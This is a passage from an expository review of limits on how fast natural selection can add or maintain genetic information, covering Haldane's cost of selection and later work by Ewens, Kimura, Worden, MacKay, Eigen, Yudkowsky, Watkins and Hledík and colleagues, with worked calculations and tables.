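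The mathematician Warren Ewens made this objection in 1970 and recalculated the limit. If one sweep is completed every *n* generations and each raises average fitness by *s*, average fitness rises by *s*/*n* per generation. According to a theorem of R. A. Fisher's, this rise equals the relative fitness variance, *V*. The standard deviation of fitness is therefore √(*s*/*n*). In a population of a million, the fittest individual is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, so its advantage, which geneticists now call the lead, is:

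lead = 4.9 √(*s*/*n*)

If the best individual present can leave at most 10% more offspring than the average, this formula gives *n* ≈ 24 generations per substitution for *s* = 0.01, instead of 300, and only 2.4 for *s* = 0.001. Unlike Haldane's cost, this limit depends on the strength of selection, because many small differences largely average out within each individual.

Ewens (2008), in *On Haldane's 'defense of beanbag genetics'*, still considered the older calculation misguided, because multiplying the effects of separate genes across the whole genome gives absurdly high fitness values. He also noted that Haldane had estimated a fitness difference of about 40% in the peppered moth, far above 10%. This objection is weaker because Haldane had treated the moth as an unusually intense case. The moth example shows that a species can exceed 10% for a time, but not that it can do so for a million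 years.

In his posthumous 1995 paper, Kimura kept to the older reasoning. He assumed that selection could remove at most 10% of a large mammal's offspring. Combined with his threshold of 2/*N*e for the smallest advantage selection can act on, this implies that the number of genes or sites undergoing selective substitution at once cannot exceed about 5% of the effective population size, or about 1,000 for humans if that size is 20,000. Ewens's objection applies here too, because Kimura counted the losses relative to an individual with every good variant.

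### One death for many sweeps

Haldane also assumed that genes affect survival independently. The biologist John Maynard Smith questioned this in 1968 with a model in which the least fit half of the population dies each generation and the rest do equally well, which geneticists call truncation selection. An animal in the bottom half usually has bad variants of many genes, so its death counts towards many sweeps.

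Suppose, for example, that 10,000 sites vary independently and that the better variant is present in half the copies of each. With one copy per site, the average individual has 5,000 good variants, with a standard deviation of 50. If the half of the population with fewer good variants dies, the survivors average about 5,040. The good variant's frequency has risen from 50% to 50.4% at every site, as it would if each good variant gave an advantage of 1.6%. By Haldane's accounting, that change would take 80 selective deaths for every member of the population in a single generation, whereas truncation takes one death per survivor.

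Matheson and colleagues point out that Maynard Smith also assumed that the survivors could always restore the population, so it is unclear how much of his faster evolution came from truncation and how much from unlimited reproduction. In the example, most of it comes from truncation. If only the lowest tenth dies, the survivors still average about 5,010 good variants. By Haldane's method, this would require almost 20 deaths per member of the population, but with truncation it requires only one death for every nine survivors.

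Crow accepted that truncation fairly describes how breeders select their best animals, but he doubted that much natural selection has such a sharp cut-off. Luck also has a large effect on survival and fertility, so many animals with good genes die and many with poor ones breed. Crow guessed that natural selection falls somewhere between truncation and Haldane's model.

### A limited supply of offspring

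In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein independently derived a limit that does not depend on an ideal individual. Suppose each adult has *k* offspring that survive accidents and other causes of death unrelated to their genes. A population of *N* adults then has (*k* − 1)*N* more offspring than it needs to replace itself. This reproductive excess is the most that selection can remove in a generation without shrinking the population.

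If selection uses the whole excess, a fraction 1/*k* of the offspring survive. When many genes each cause a small share of the deaths, the shares add up to ln(*k*) per generation. One sweep costs −ln(*p*₀) in total, so the minimum average spacing between sweeps is:

*n* = −ln(*p*₀) ÷ ln(*k*)

With *p*₀ = 10⁻⁴ and *k* = 1.1, this is 97 generations, which is also how long a variant would take to grow from 1 in 10,000 to the entire population if its numbers rose by 10% every generation. In Nelson's population of 10,000 with ten young each, the same formula gives four generations.

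Nei and Felsenstein interpreted the limit differently. Nei considered a population whose size depends on food, space or disease. Most of its surplus offspring would die anyway, so selection only affects which ones die. Evolution cannot go faster than the limit, but the population is in no danger of dying out. Felsenstein considered a species whose environment keeps getting worse. If it has too few offspring to adapt in time, it dies out.

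This difference caused much confusion. Williams (1997) asked in a newsgroup thread, *Haldane's "The Cost of Natural Selection"*, why Haldane had considered only a worsening environment and not a new mutation that is simply better. Felsenstein replied that the cost comes from the worsening environment, not from the selection that responds to it, and that a favourable mutation in a stable environment has no cost. Walter ReMine, who has used Haldane's dilemma to argue against evolution, objected that nothing can go from few copies to many without surplus births. Both points are correct, because a beneficial mutation doesn't harm the population but still can't spread faster than its carriers multiply.

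### What the limits allow in the human line

About 240,000 generations have passed on the human side since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Dividing this by each limit gives the largest number of adaptive substitutions it would allow:

| Limit | Assumptions | Generations per substitution | Maximum since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | cost of 30 population sizes, 10% intensity | 300 | 800 |
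| Nei and Felsenstein | *p*₀ = 10⁻⁴, *k* = 1.1 | 97 | 2,500 |
| | *p*₀ = 10⁻⁴, *k* = 2 | 13 | 18,000 |
| Ewens | *s* = 0.01, lead of 10% | 24 | 10,000 |
| | *s* = 0.001, lead of 10% | 2.4 | 100,000 |

The difference between 800 and 2,500 comes almost entirely from the assumed cost of a sweep, which is 30 times the population size in one case and 9.2 times in the other. With a cost of 30, Nei and Felsenstein's formula gives one substitution every 315 generations, nearly the same as Haldane's limit. A new mutation in a population of 20,000 people starts as one copy in 40,000. If one copy gives half the benefit of two, the sweep's cost is about 21 times the population size, which allows about 1,100 substitutions when *k* is 1.1.

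The value of *k* matters even more, and nobody has measured it for early humans. If women averaged six children and a third of them died for reasons unrelated to their genes, four would remain, or two for each adult, so *k* would be 2. That alone raises the maximum from 2,500 to 18,000. Removing harmful mutations also uses up some of the excess, and Kimura thought it could take a considerable part.

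Even the highest figure in the table is far below the roughly 4 million substitutions that the limit from recombination would allow. A simulation with plausible human mutation rates produced only about 10,000 in the same time, because beneficial mutations were scarce. Haldane's limit would rule out that many substitutions, but Ewens's limit would allow ten times as many, since the mutations in the simulation had an advantage of 0.1%.

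Nelson applies Haldane's limit to the human and chimpanzee lines, with up to 500,000 generations in each, and gets about 3,300 adaptive differences. He asks whether so few could explain everything that distinguishes the two species. He notes that their genomes differ at about 30 million bases, which would require 30 substitutions per generation in each line if selection had driven every one. That rate is a good reason to think that most of the differences are neutral, but it doesn't justify a maximum of 3,300 for the rest. The maximum depends on Haldane's assumptions that selective deaths equal 10% of the population each generation and that each substitution requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population.

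### Selective deaths in a field experiment

For decades biologists repeated the 10% figure without testing it. To measure it, Matheson and colleagues first extended Nei and Felsenstein's theory to more complicated life cycles. They divide the life cycle into stages, such as producing seeds, germinating and growing to adulthood. At each stage, the selective deaths are those that would not have happened if every individual had survived as well as the best genotype present. For fertility, they count how many fewer offspring each genotype produces than the most fertile one.

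The reproductive excess also differs from stage to stage. It is the number of individuals left at the end of a stage minus the smallest number that could still restore the population by the same point in the next cycle. For example, a researcher might let a laboratory culture of microbes grow large, then discard 99% of it and add fresh food. The culture needs more than 100 cells just before this dilution to be reasonably sure that any remain, but a few cells may be enough just after it.

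When selection acts at more than one stage, the stages affect one another. The death of a full-grown tree means fewer seeds, but it also opens a gap in the canopy where saplings can grow. How much the death reduces the excess among seeds and saplings depends on how crowded the forest is and which stage the crowding affects. Matheson and colleagues therefore conclude that no general formula for a speed limit exists. Nei and Felsenstein's formula remains correct when selection acts at a single stage.

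Many selective deaths can also produce little lasting adaptation, because their effects on gene frequencies can cancel out. If summer favours one variant of a gene and winter favours another, selection causes deaths in both seasons, yet the frequencies may end the year where they began. Similarly, if a variant helps seedlings but harms adults, selection can cause deaths at both stages without making the variant more common.

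The data came from an earlier experiment on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant geneticists use as a model species. Researchers had grown 517 genotypes in eight conditions, which combined two locations, two levels of watering and two planting densities. In each crowded pot they sowed 30 seeds of one genotype and counted how many became adults. In each of the other pots they sowed about ten seeds, kept one randomly chosen seedling and recorded whether it survived.

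Matheson and colleagues compared each genotype's survival with that of the best of the 517, after correcting for the luck that partly put it first. They found no significant differences in the number of seeds per plant, so their results concern only survival. The proportion of deaths that were selective ranged from 8.5% to 95%. It was highest in crowded, dry pots in Madrid and much lower where plants had plenty of water. The paper's abstract gives a figure above 10% for every condition, but the lowest is slightly below that.

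These percentages are not directly comparable with Haldane's 10%, because they are shares of deaths and his was roughly a share of all offspring. Among the London babies, 4.5% died and about 3% died selectively, so two-thirds of the deaths were selective even though the intensity was only 0.03. If 10% of plants die and 95% of those deaths are selective, the intensity is 0.1, the same as Haldane's figure. If half the plants die and the selective share stays at 95%, the intensity is 0.67. Mortality was probably high in the dry, crowded pots, so selection there probably exceeded Haldane's figure by a wide margin.

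The experiment covered a single season with seeds that researchers had planted and tended. More wild seeds die by accident, which would leave fewer deaths for selection to use. The genotypes also came from many parts of the species' range, so they probably differed more in drought tolerance than neighbouring plants in one population would. Matheson and colleagues call the analysis a proof of principle and say it needs repeating in natural conditions and in species with fewer offspring. An *Arabidopsis* plant can produce thousands of seeds, whereas few women have had more than 20 children.

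## Limits on the information selection can add per generation

Haldane's limit treats every substitution as equal, whether the variant began in half the population or in a single individual. Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), gave each substitution a weight in bits according to how improbable it was at the start. If a fraction *p*₀ of gene copies carry a variant and selection spreads it to everyone, the gain is:

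information = −log₂(*p*₀)

A variant that starts in half the population gains 1 bit, and one that starts at 1 in 10,000 gains 13.3 bits.

A sweep that takes an allele from frequency *p*₀ to fixation adds −log₂(*p*₀) bits of information. In the simplest case, Haldane's cost of selection for that sweep is −ln(*p*₀) selective deaths per member of the population. One selective death per member of the population therefore adds 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits, whatever the starting frequency.

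Kimura therefore concluded that a species gains information in proportion to its substitutional load, the fitness it loses while better variants replace worse ones. He used a load of 0.199, about twice Haldane's figure of 0.1, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago. That would take about 350 million generations, or one every 17 months. The total is 12.5 megabytes, about a sixtieth of the most a human genome could hold. Kimura interpreted it as the information that made higher animals better organised than their Cambrian ancestors.

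The load of 0.199 came from a theoretical principle, not from measurements, and Haldane's figure would halve the total. A bigger problem is that the total includes gains that did not last. Suppose selection replaces one base with another and later reverses the change, with the favoured base starting at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each time. Kimura's method adds 26.6 bits to the total, even though the DNA ends as it began.

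### Worden's limit on traits

In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit on the information in an organism's traits, which he defines as anything a biologist can measure in its body or behaviour. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates the result. Worden prefers traits to DNA because selection acts on traits, and because the amount of DNA in a genome is a poor guide to how much useful design it contains.

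Worden's measure depends on how closely the members of a species cluster around the same values. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of a trait also adds one bit, as when the weights in a species narrow from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg.

His limit on the long-term gain is log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is the number of offspring per pair, not the population size. In a stable population, two of a pair's *N* offspring survive to breed on average, and selecting the best 2/*N* of a group provides log₂(*N*/2) bits. The limit is therefore 1 bit per generation with four offspring per pair, and 3 bits with sixteen. It applies to the total across all traits in the whole species, however many pairs there are.

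The formula is essentially Nei and Felsenstein's limit expressed in bits. With four offspring per pair, a variant that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs 13.3 bits, and so at least 13 generations. Their formula gives the same minimum when each adult has two offspring. Worden added an argument that sex, finite numbers and divided populations do not raise the limit, though he acknowledges that his proof was not rigorous. He also allows for short-term exceptions. For example, if moles lost their eyes but kept the genes for building them, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

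Worden applied the limit to brains, using his figure of 100 million generations since early animals. If animals gained one bit per generation and a tenth of that information went into the brain, the brain gained 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. He calls this an approximate upper limit on the design complexity of any animal brain.

The tenth is only an illustration, and the total would be several times higher if generations were shorter. Our ancestors also included fish, many of which lay thousands of eggs. At 10,000 eggs per pair, the formula gives a limit of 12 bits per generation, although selection could add only part of this because so many eggs die by accident. Even if the formula is right, 10 million bits could be too low by a factor of ten or more.

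Worden also concluded that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is new, because brains in the human line have been growing rapidly for only about 2 million years. At 25 years per generation, that is 80,000 generations. A tenth of a bit per generation would give 8,000 bits, or 0.08% of his total for the brain. Three bits per generation, all devoted to the brain, would give 2.4%. He argued that human brains have more circuits than those of other primates but few new kinds of circuit, and that language mostly reuses older abilities.

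That may be true, but the limit does not establish it. Worden's measure rises when the members of a species become more alike, so it would not rise if the average brain tripled in size while the relative spread stayed the same. A small amount of information can also have large effects, since a few mutations that delay when brain cells stop dividing could produce many more cells.

Worden's use of bits to argue against a theory of language is less convincing still. Noam Chomsky and others have proposed that the mental operation behind recursive grammar appeared in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. Worden supposes that this event required 24 bits of new design in one individual, in a breeding population of about 2¹³ people. He rejects the theory because the chance of this is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. But if that is the chance in each generation, the event would be expected about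 four times in the 8,000 generations available.

### MacKay's model with recombination

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in a 1999 paper and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each with a good setting and a bad one, and an individual's fitness is its number of good settings. The population doubles each generation, then the less fit half dies before breeding. The population gains up to about one bit per generation without recombination, and on the order of √*G* bits with it.

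If a genome has *G* = 10⁸ sites and their settings are random at the start, the average individual has 50 million good settings, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2, or 5,000. When the less fit half dies, the average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good settings.

Without sex, the survivors copy themselves. After a few more rounds, most of the population descends from a few of the best original genomes, which leaves selection little variation to act on except new mutations. With sex, each child gets about half of its settings from each parent. The children therefore differ again from one another by thousands of good settings, and selection can add about 3,000 more in each following generation. This selection scheme is the truncation selection that Maynard Smith proposed, applied to a very large number of sites.

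However, good settings are not the same as bits of information. The first generation of selection raises the chance of a good setting at each site from 50% to only 50.004%. This amounts to less than half a bit for the whole genome by the divergence measure that Hledík and colleagues use, which compares the results of evolution with and without selection. The gain is so small because half of all genomes are better than the median even without selection.

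But as long as the shift is small, the information grows as the square of the shift, so later generations add much more than early ones. In a large population with thorough recombination, nearly every site would have the good setting after about 25,000 generations, which amounts to 10⁸ bits, or an average of 4,000 per generation. A population that doubles each generation has four offspring per pair, so Worden's formula would allow only 25,000 bits in the same time.

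The model starts with far more useful variation than real populations have. Every site varies, and half the population already has the good setting. Two copies of the human genome differ at only about 3 million bases, and most of those differences probably have no effect on fitness. Even if they all affected fitness equally, the first round of selection would add about 1,000 good settings instead of 4,000.

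### Worden's reply

Worden replied in 2022, six years after MacKay's death, that MacKay had never properly defined the information he was counting, and that only an observer who already knows which settings are good can identify the good ones. This is a fair criticism of counting settings, but the limit still fails, because MacKay's model also exceeds it on the divergence measure. The model would even exceed it on Worden's own measure if each site controlled a separate visible trait.

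He mainly objected to the assumption that the effects of separate sites add up, which he called absurd. A protein has to fold correctly as a whole, and nobody can build a working one by improving bases one at a time in any order. A cycle of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one of its enzymes fails. The effects of genes therefore multiply, so if one is zero, the product is zero. An eye or a brain also needs many parts that fit together.

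Truncation selection gives the same result whether good settings add to fitness or multiply it, because it depends only on how individuals rank. If each good setting multiplies fitness by 1.001, the individuals with the most good settings are still the fittest. A variant that disables an essential protein multiplies fitness by zero, which does change the ranking, but selection keeps such variants rare. Much of the variation within a species consists of small differences. Hledík and colleagues note that, according to genome-wide studies, many traits depend on large numbers of genes that each have a small effect. Adding up these effects is a reasonable approximation.

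Worden also argued that MacKay's model requires an incredible coincidence, in which enormous numbers of different organisms have exactly the same fitness. This happens because a genome of *G* sites has only *G* + 1 possible fitness totals. The ties arise only because MacKay gave every site the same effect. Slightly unequal effects would remove them and barely change the speed of evolution.

To show that evolution is slow, Worden imagined a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 right at random is about 1 in 10¹², so he divided the change into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At each stage, about one individual in 16 has the right version by chance, and this version takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten successive stages take about 1,300 generations, so selection adds about 0.03 bits per generation.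 He could not think of a way for sexual reproduction to speed this up.

Sex would speed up the organ's evolution if each of the ten improvements helped by itself. All ten could then spread through the population at once and come together in the same descendants, so the organ would take about 130 generations instead of 1,300. If each improvement were useless until the previous one was in place, as may be true for parts of a complex organ, Worden's figure of 1,300 would be more accurate.

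The online summary *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* says that Worden's figure must either be wrong or rest on additional assumptions. MacKay had identified one such assumption, that an individual's chance of having children depends on its genes and not on its competitors. Worden dismissed this assumption as irrelevant, but it is crucial because competition allows one death to count towards thousands of sweeps, so his figure is not a general limit on selection.

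MacKay's model shows how fast selection can gather useful variants that already exist, but not how long the first working protein or the first eye took to arise. Recombination can slow adaptation that depends on particular combinations of variants, because it breaks those combinations up.

### A general bound for finite populations

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that applies whether or not the effects of genes simply add together. They use their divergence measure at three levels: the mix of genotypes in a population, a single genome drawn from it, and a trait. A trait can't hold more information than the genome, and the genome can't hold more than the population, so a limit on the population applies to all three.

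Unlike Worden's measure, theirs detects a change in the average. Suppose weights in a species would be 50 ± 10 kg without selection and are 60 ± 10 kg with it. By their measure, selection has added 0.72 bits, although the spread is the same.

Their limit on the gain in one generation is:

Δ*D* ≤ *kN*⟨*C*⟩

*D* is the information at the population level, *N* is the population size, and *k* is the number of parents that selection helps to choose for each offspring. Asexual species have a *k* of one, and sexual species have a *k* of two if selection acts on both parents. The angle brackets mean an average over the states the population might be in. *C* is the cost of selection, which depends on how much fitness varies:

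*C* = Σ *x* *w* log₂ *w*

Here *x* is the share of the population with a given genotype and *w* is that genotype's relative fitness. In the earlier example of a population split evenly between relative fitnesses of 1.1 and 0.9, *C*, the information in one choice of parent, is 0.0072 bits. When fitness differences are small, *C* is close to *V*/(2 ln 2), where *V* is the variance in relative fitness. In the example *V* is 0.01, so the approximation also gives 0.0072 bits.

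The proof compares a population's likely histories under selection with its likely histories without selection. Each new generation involves *kN* choices of a parent, and each choice adds *C* bits on average to the divergence between the two sets of histories. The total divergence, including any present at the start, is the divergence in the final population plus the divergence in how it got there. The information in the final population therefore can't exceed what it had at the start plus what all the choices added.

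For a sexual population of 10,000 with *V* = 0.1, *C* is about 0.072 bits, so the limit is:

2 × 10,000 × 0.072 ≈ 1,400 bits per generation

That is enough to specify about 700 bases. On the older view, which Hledík and colleagues trace to Kimura and Worden, the gain could not exceed the cost, which is 0.072 bits here. The new limit is *kN* times higher, or 20,000 times in this case.

### Why weak selection is efficient

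A population gets close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Hledík and colleagues show this with a single beneficial mutation that either takes over or dies out before another appears. The information gained depends only on how far selection raises its chance of taking over. The table applies their formulas to an idealised population of 20,000 with one gene copy each:

| Advantage *s* | *N* × *s* | Average gain in bits | Bits the limit allows | Share achieved |
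|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.0078 | 0.028 | 28% |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.00019 | 0.00022 | 86% |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 0.000045 | 0.000047 | 95% |

A mutation with a 1% advantage adds by far the most information, but it uses disproportionately more fitness variance. About 3,200 mutations, each with a 0.005% advantage, would together add as much information and use roughly a nineteenth of the variance.

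The difference arises because much of the variance goes into making a mutation spread faster, and that speed leaves no trace in the final genome. A neutral mutation that happens to take over a population of this size needs about 40,000 generations on average, while one with a 1% advantage needs only about 2,000. When selection is weak, drift still causes most of the changes in a mutation's frequency, and selection only biases their direction.

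In the most extreme case, only the carrier of the new mutation reproduces, so everyone in the next generation has it. This adds log₂(20,000), or 14.3 bits, and the cost *C* is also 14.3. Selection this strong therefore adds one bit per unit of cost, whereas weak selection can add up to 20,000. Kimura's and Worden's limits were much stricter because their calculations left out genetic drift, so selection alone had to spread a variant.

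In MacKay's model, spreading selection over many genes also increases the total change in gene frequencies for a given fitness variance. If all the variants are equally common, one gene that raises fitness by 1% contributes as much to the variance as 100 genes that each raise it by 0.1%. But the 100 smaller advantages add up to 10%, so selection produces ten times as much total change in each generation.

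### How close real populations come

Hledík and colleagues illustrate their limit with a sexual species that has an effective size of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, which corresponds to a *V* of about 0.042. (The paper gives 0.018, which doesn't fit its formula.) The species could gain 600 bits per generation. At that rate, it would accumulate 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's maximum. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions can reverse earlier adaptation. Some fitness variance also comes from removing harmful mutations, which maintains existing information without adding any.

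Time also limits how much information selection can add. In the simulations with continuing mutation, information accumulated over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate. For a single base in the human genome, with a mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, that is more than 80 million generations, about 350 times the number since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Weak selection on huge numbers of sites may be efficient, but in the human line it would have had time to add only a small part of the information it could eventually accumulate.

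A limit of 1,400 bits per generation adds up to about 350 million bits since that split. The earlier simulation, with 20 new beneficial mutations per generation, each with an advantage of 0.1%, would gain only about 0.2 bits per generation, or roughly 50,000 bits in all. The figure of 20 mutations was a guess, but the true number would have to be thousands of times higher for the limit to matter.

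In very large populations the limit is too high to be useful. For 10¹² asexual bacteria with a *V* of 0.1, it is 7 × 10¹⁰ bits per generation, or 11,000 times the maximum of 6.4 million bits that a genome of 3.2 million bases can hold. Competition between beneficial mutations slows adaptation long before such a population reaches the limit.

The fitness flux theorem gives another limit, based on the rate at which a population is adapting instead of its fitness variance. In simulations by Hledík and colleagues, the variance limit was tighter at first, when most selection was producing new adaptation. The fitness flux limit became tighter later, when the population had stopped improving but selection was still removing harmful mutations.

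### The value of information about the environment

Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025), in *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, examined how much a population can benefit from information. They studied self-copying molecules in a reactor, such as a pond that water flows through. The light on the pond is strong on some days and weak on others, and each favours a different molecule. The pond's productivity is the average rate at which molecules wash out of it, perhaps to colonise other ponds.

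If the favoured molecule makes up only a share *q* of the total when a day begins, the pond loses some productivity while that molecule grows:

loss = (φ/τη) × ln(1/*q*)

Here φ is the rate at which water flows through, τ is the length of the day, and η is how fast the favoured molecule copies itself. The formula assumes that the total amount of molecules starts at its steady level.

Suppose both kinds of light are equally likely and each molecule starts with half the total. Knowing the day's light in advance would provide one bit of information, and a pond that started with only the right molecule would avoid a loss of (φ/τη) × ln 2. With φ = 1, η = 3 and a day of τ = 10 time units, the saving is 0.023, or about 3.5% of the steady productivity of 0.67. If days were ten times as long, the saving would be about 0.35%.

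A pond can get some of this benefit without senses or genes. If the mixture does not fully reset overnight, it retains a trace of the previous day's light, which helps when similar days tend to follow one another. Piñero and colleagues applied their theory to a real system of light-driven molecules and proposed an experiment to detect the effect. Their results limit how much a population can benefit from information it already has, not how fast selection can add information, so they do not settle the older dispute.

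The four limits on that rate differ in what they count as well as in how much they allow:

| Source | What it counts | Main assumptions | What it allows per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Improbability of each completed sweep | No drift; gains are proportional to selective deaths | 0.29 bits at a load of 0.199 |
| Worden | How closely a species' traits cluster | No drift; survival does not depend on competitors | log₂(*N*/2) bits, or 1 bit for four offspring per pair |
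| MacKay | Good settings in the genome | Small effects that add up, truncation selection, thorough recombination and plentiful variation | About √*G* bits, or 10,000 for *G* = 10⁸ |
| Hledík and colleagues | Divergence from evolution without selection | Any form of selection, but only weak selection on each gene gets close to the limit | *kN*⟨*C*⟩ bits, or 1,400 for a sexual population of 10,000 with *V* = 0.1 |

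## Limits on the information selection can maintain against mutation

Every generation copies its DNA with errors. A child's two copies of the genome contain about 6 billion bases, and at 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ errors per base, about 70 are new mutations. A mutation in working DNA is far more likely to damage it than to improve it. Without selection, the damage would build up until even essential genes were random sequence. Selection therefore has to keep removing errors just to preserve existing information. The amount it can preserve may have a limit, separate from the limit on how many bits it can add in a generation.

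### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out such a limit in 1971, while studying how life could have begun. Suppose that all *L* bases of a genome have to be right and that each has a chance *u* of being miscopied. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)^*L*, or about e^(−*uL*). If a perfect genome leaves σ times as many copies as a damaged one, it can hold its share of the population only if σe^(−*uL*) is at least one. The longest genome that selection can maintain is therefore:

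*L* = ln(σ) ÷ *u*

Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, damaged genomes displace the perfect one, even though they are less fit, because too few of the perfect genome's copies are accurate. The threshold depends only weakly on the advantage σ, and raising σ from 2 to 10 moves it from 0.69/*u* to 2.3/*u*.

If the first self-copying molecules made one error in every 100 bases, selection for a sequence with a twofold advantage could have maintained only 69 bases. That is much too short to encode an enzyme that copies accurately, so it is hard to see how early life acquired one.

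Some viruses have mutation rates close to the threshold. Poliovirus has about 7,500 bases and makes roughly one copying error per 10,000 bases, so a little under half of its copies are perfect. In cell cultures, a dose of the drug ribavirin raised the virus's mutation rate about tenfold and destroyed more than 99% of its infectivity. The formula gives only one perfect copy in 1,800 at that rate, but many mutations do no harm.

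Bacterial genomes are far smaller than the maximum that selection can maintain against mutation. At three errors per ten billion bases, a twofold fitness advantage could maintain 2.3 billion bases, about 700 times the length of an average bacterial genome.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate the limit for mammals. He began with an old rule in genetics, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that always kills its carrier causes one death, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. Removing a mild mutation therefore takes as many deaths as removing a severe one.

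He then adopted Worden's idea that selection provides about one bit per generation when parents have four children and two survive. With 10⁻⁸ errors per base, a genome with 10⁸ meaningful bases gets one harmful mutation each time it is copied. He assumed that one bit of selection could offset no more than this. At two bits per base, 10⁸ bases hold 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes. He concluded that nearly all the rest of the human genome is junk, meaning DNA whose sequence makes no difference to its carrier.

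The Human Genome Project found no more than 25,000 protein-coding genes, which Yudkowsky thought supported him. The support is weak because the coding parts of 20,000 genes take up only about 27 million bases, and the number of genes is not a measure of how much other DNA helps to control them.

In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a genome with a good enough error-correcting code could hold far more than 25 megabytes. Engineers use such codes to store data reliably on unreliable hardware, adding redundant bits that let a computer detect and correct errors. Aaronson doubted that evolution had ever produced a good enough code, and noted that one that worked too well would also block useful mutations.

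### One death, many mutations

Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check his result, and its output contradicted it. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, and the better half of the children survived. Another commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program to run faster and tried it with 1,000 individuals, each with 1,000 sites that mutation could damage but not repair. He varied the mutation rate from 3% to 14% per site. Yudkowsky's argument implies that halving the rate should double the number of sites that selection can keep intact. In the simulation, the number varied with the inverse square of the rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the number of intact sites. At a rate of 0.5%, selection kept 947 of the 1,000 sites intact, while the maximum under the one-bit argument is 200.

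According to a later summary on LessWrong, the mistake is to infer from "one mutation, one death" that each death removes only one mutation. Suppose people carry an average of 10,000 harmful mutations each. If mating shuffles them at random, the standard deviation is about 100, and the half of the population with the fewest mutations has about 80 fewer than average. When the other half dies, selection offsets about 80 new mutations per child. A child actually gets only about 70, so even a genome in which every base mattered could persist.

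The inverse square follows from the same reasoning. If a fixed share of *G* sites has errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors per genome grows with √*G*, and so does the number of errors that selection can remove in a generation. Mutation adds about μ*G* errors per generation, so removal and mutation balance when *G* is around 1/μ².

Yudkowsky added a warning to his post and withdrew the calculation of 25 megabytes, though he still thought that some limit exists. The genome may still hold no more than 25 megabytes, even though his argument for that limit failed. The simulation also uses truncation selection, which is probably more effective than selection in nature.

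### Breeding as a way to send messages

The inverse square also appears in Watkins's more formal treatment, *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. Watkins imagines that a geneticist, Alice, is in prison and can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies breed in each of many generations, then releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one outside and reads its genome. The most information she can send, the channel capacity, is also the most that selection can keep in a genome. Bob gets only one fly because every animal has to carry all the information needed to build it.

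In Watkins's model, each site has two possible settings, mutation flips a site with probability *u*, and the breeder keeps the half of the population that best matches a target. If the genome is short enough for selection to keep every site correct, it can hold at most 0.69/*u* bits, which is Eigen's limit for a twofold selective advantage. With sex and a very long genome, the capacity rises to about 0.115/*u*². For a mutation rate of one in 1,000, that is about 115,000 bits instead of 690.

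The long genome stores only a little information at each site. With a million sites at that mutation rate, about 69% would match the target, compared with 50% by chance. Each site would hold only a tenth of a bit, but together they would hold about 100,000 bits. Watkins compares this arrangement to an error-correcting code, which Aaronson had doubted that evolution could produce. Because the information is spread across all the sites, damage to a few of them has little effect.

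Asexual species can't do this, because selection can act on little besides new mutations. Their capacity is roughly ln(*N*)/*u*, where *N* is the population size and *u* is the mutation rate. To match the sexual population's 115,000 bits at a mutation rate of one in 1,000, an asexual population would need about e¹¹⁵, or 10⁵⁰, members. Limits like those Eigen and Yudkowsky proposed are therefore roughly right for organisms that never exchange genes.

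They may also be more accurate for humans than the inverse square. Watkins's result needs a population larger than about 1/(4*u*), or 25 million at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸. The human effective size is about a thousandth of that, and in such a small population drift removes most of the variation that selection would need.

### The cost of keeping a bit

Hledík and colleagues took population size into account. They calculated how many bits selection can maintain per unit of cost, *C*, the same measure they used in their limit on gains. They started with a single site that has two variants.

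If selection removes every harmful mutation as soon as it arises, the site holds one bit, and each unit of cost maintains ln(2)/μ bits. If selection is weak, it only makes the better variant somewhat more common. The site then holds about *N*²*s*²/(2 ln 2) bits at a cost of *N*μ*s*²/(2 ln 2). Dividing the first by the second gives *N*/μ bits per unit of cost, or more exactly:

*N* ÷ [μ(1 + 4*N*μ)]

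In very large populations this becomes 1/(4μ²), the inverse square again.

With *N* = 10⁴ and μ = 10⁻⁸, the two formulas differ by a factor of more than 14,000. The second row of the table uses a cost of 0.072, which corresponds to a relative fitness variance of 0.1.

| | Strong selection | Weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bits maintained per unit of cost | 6.9 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| Total at a cost of 0.072 | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 megabytes) | 7 × 10¹⁰ bits (9 gigabytes) |

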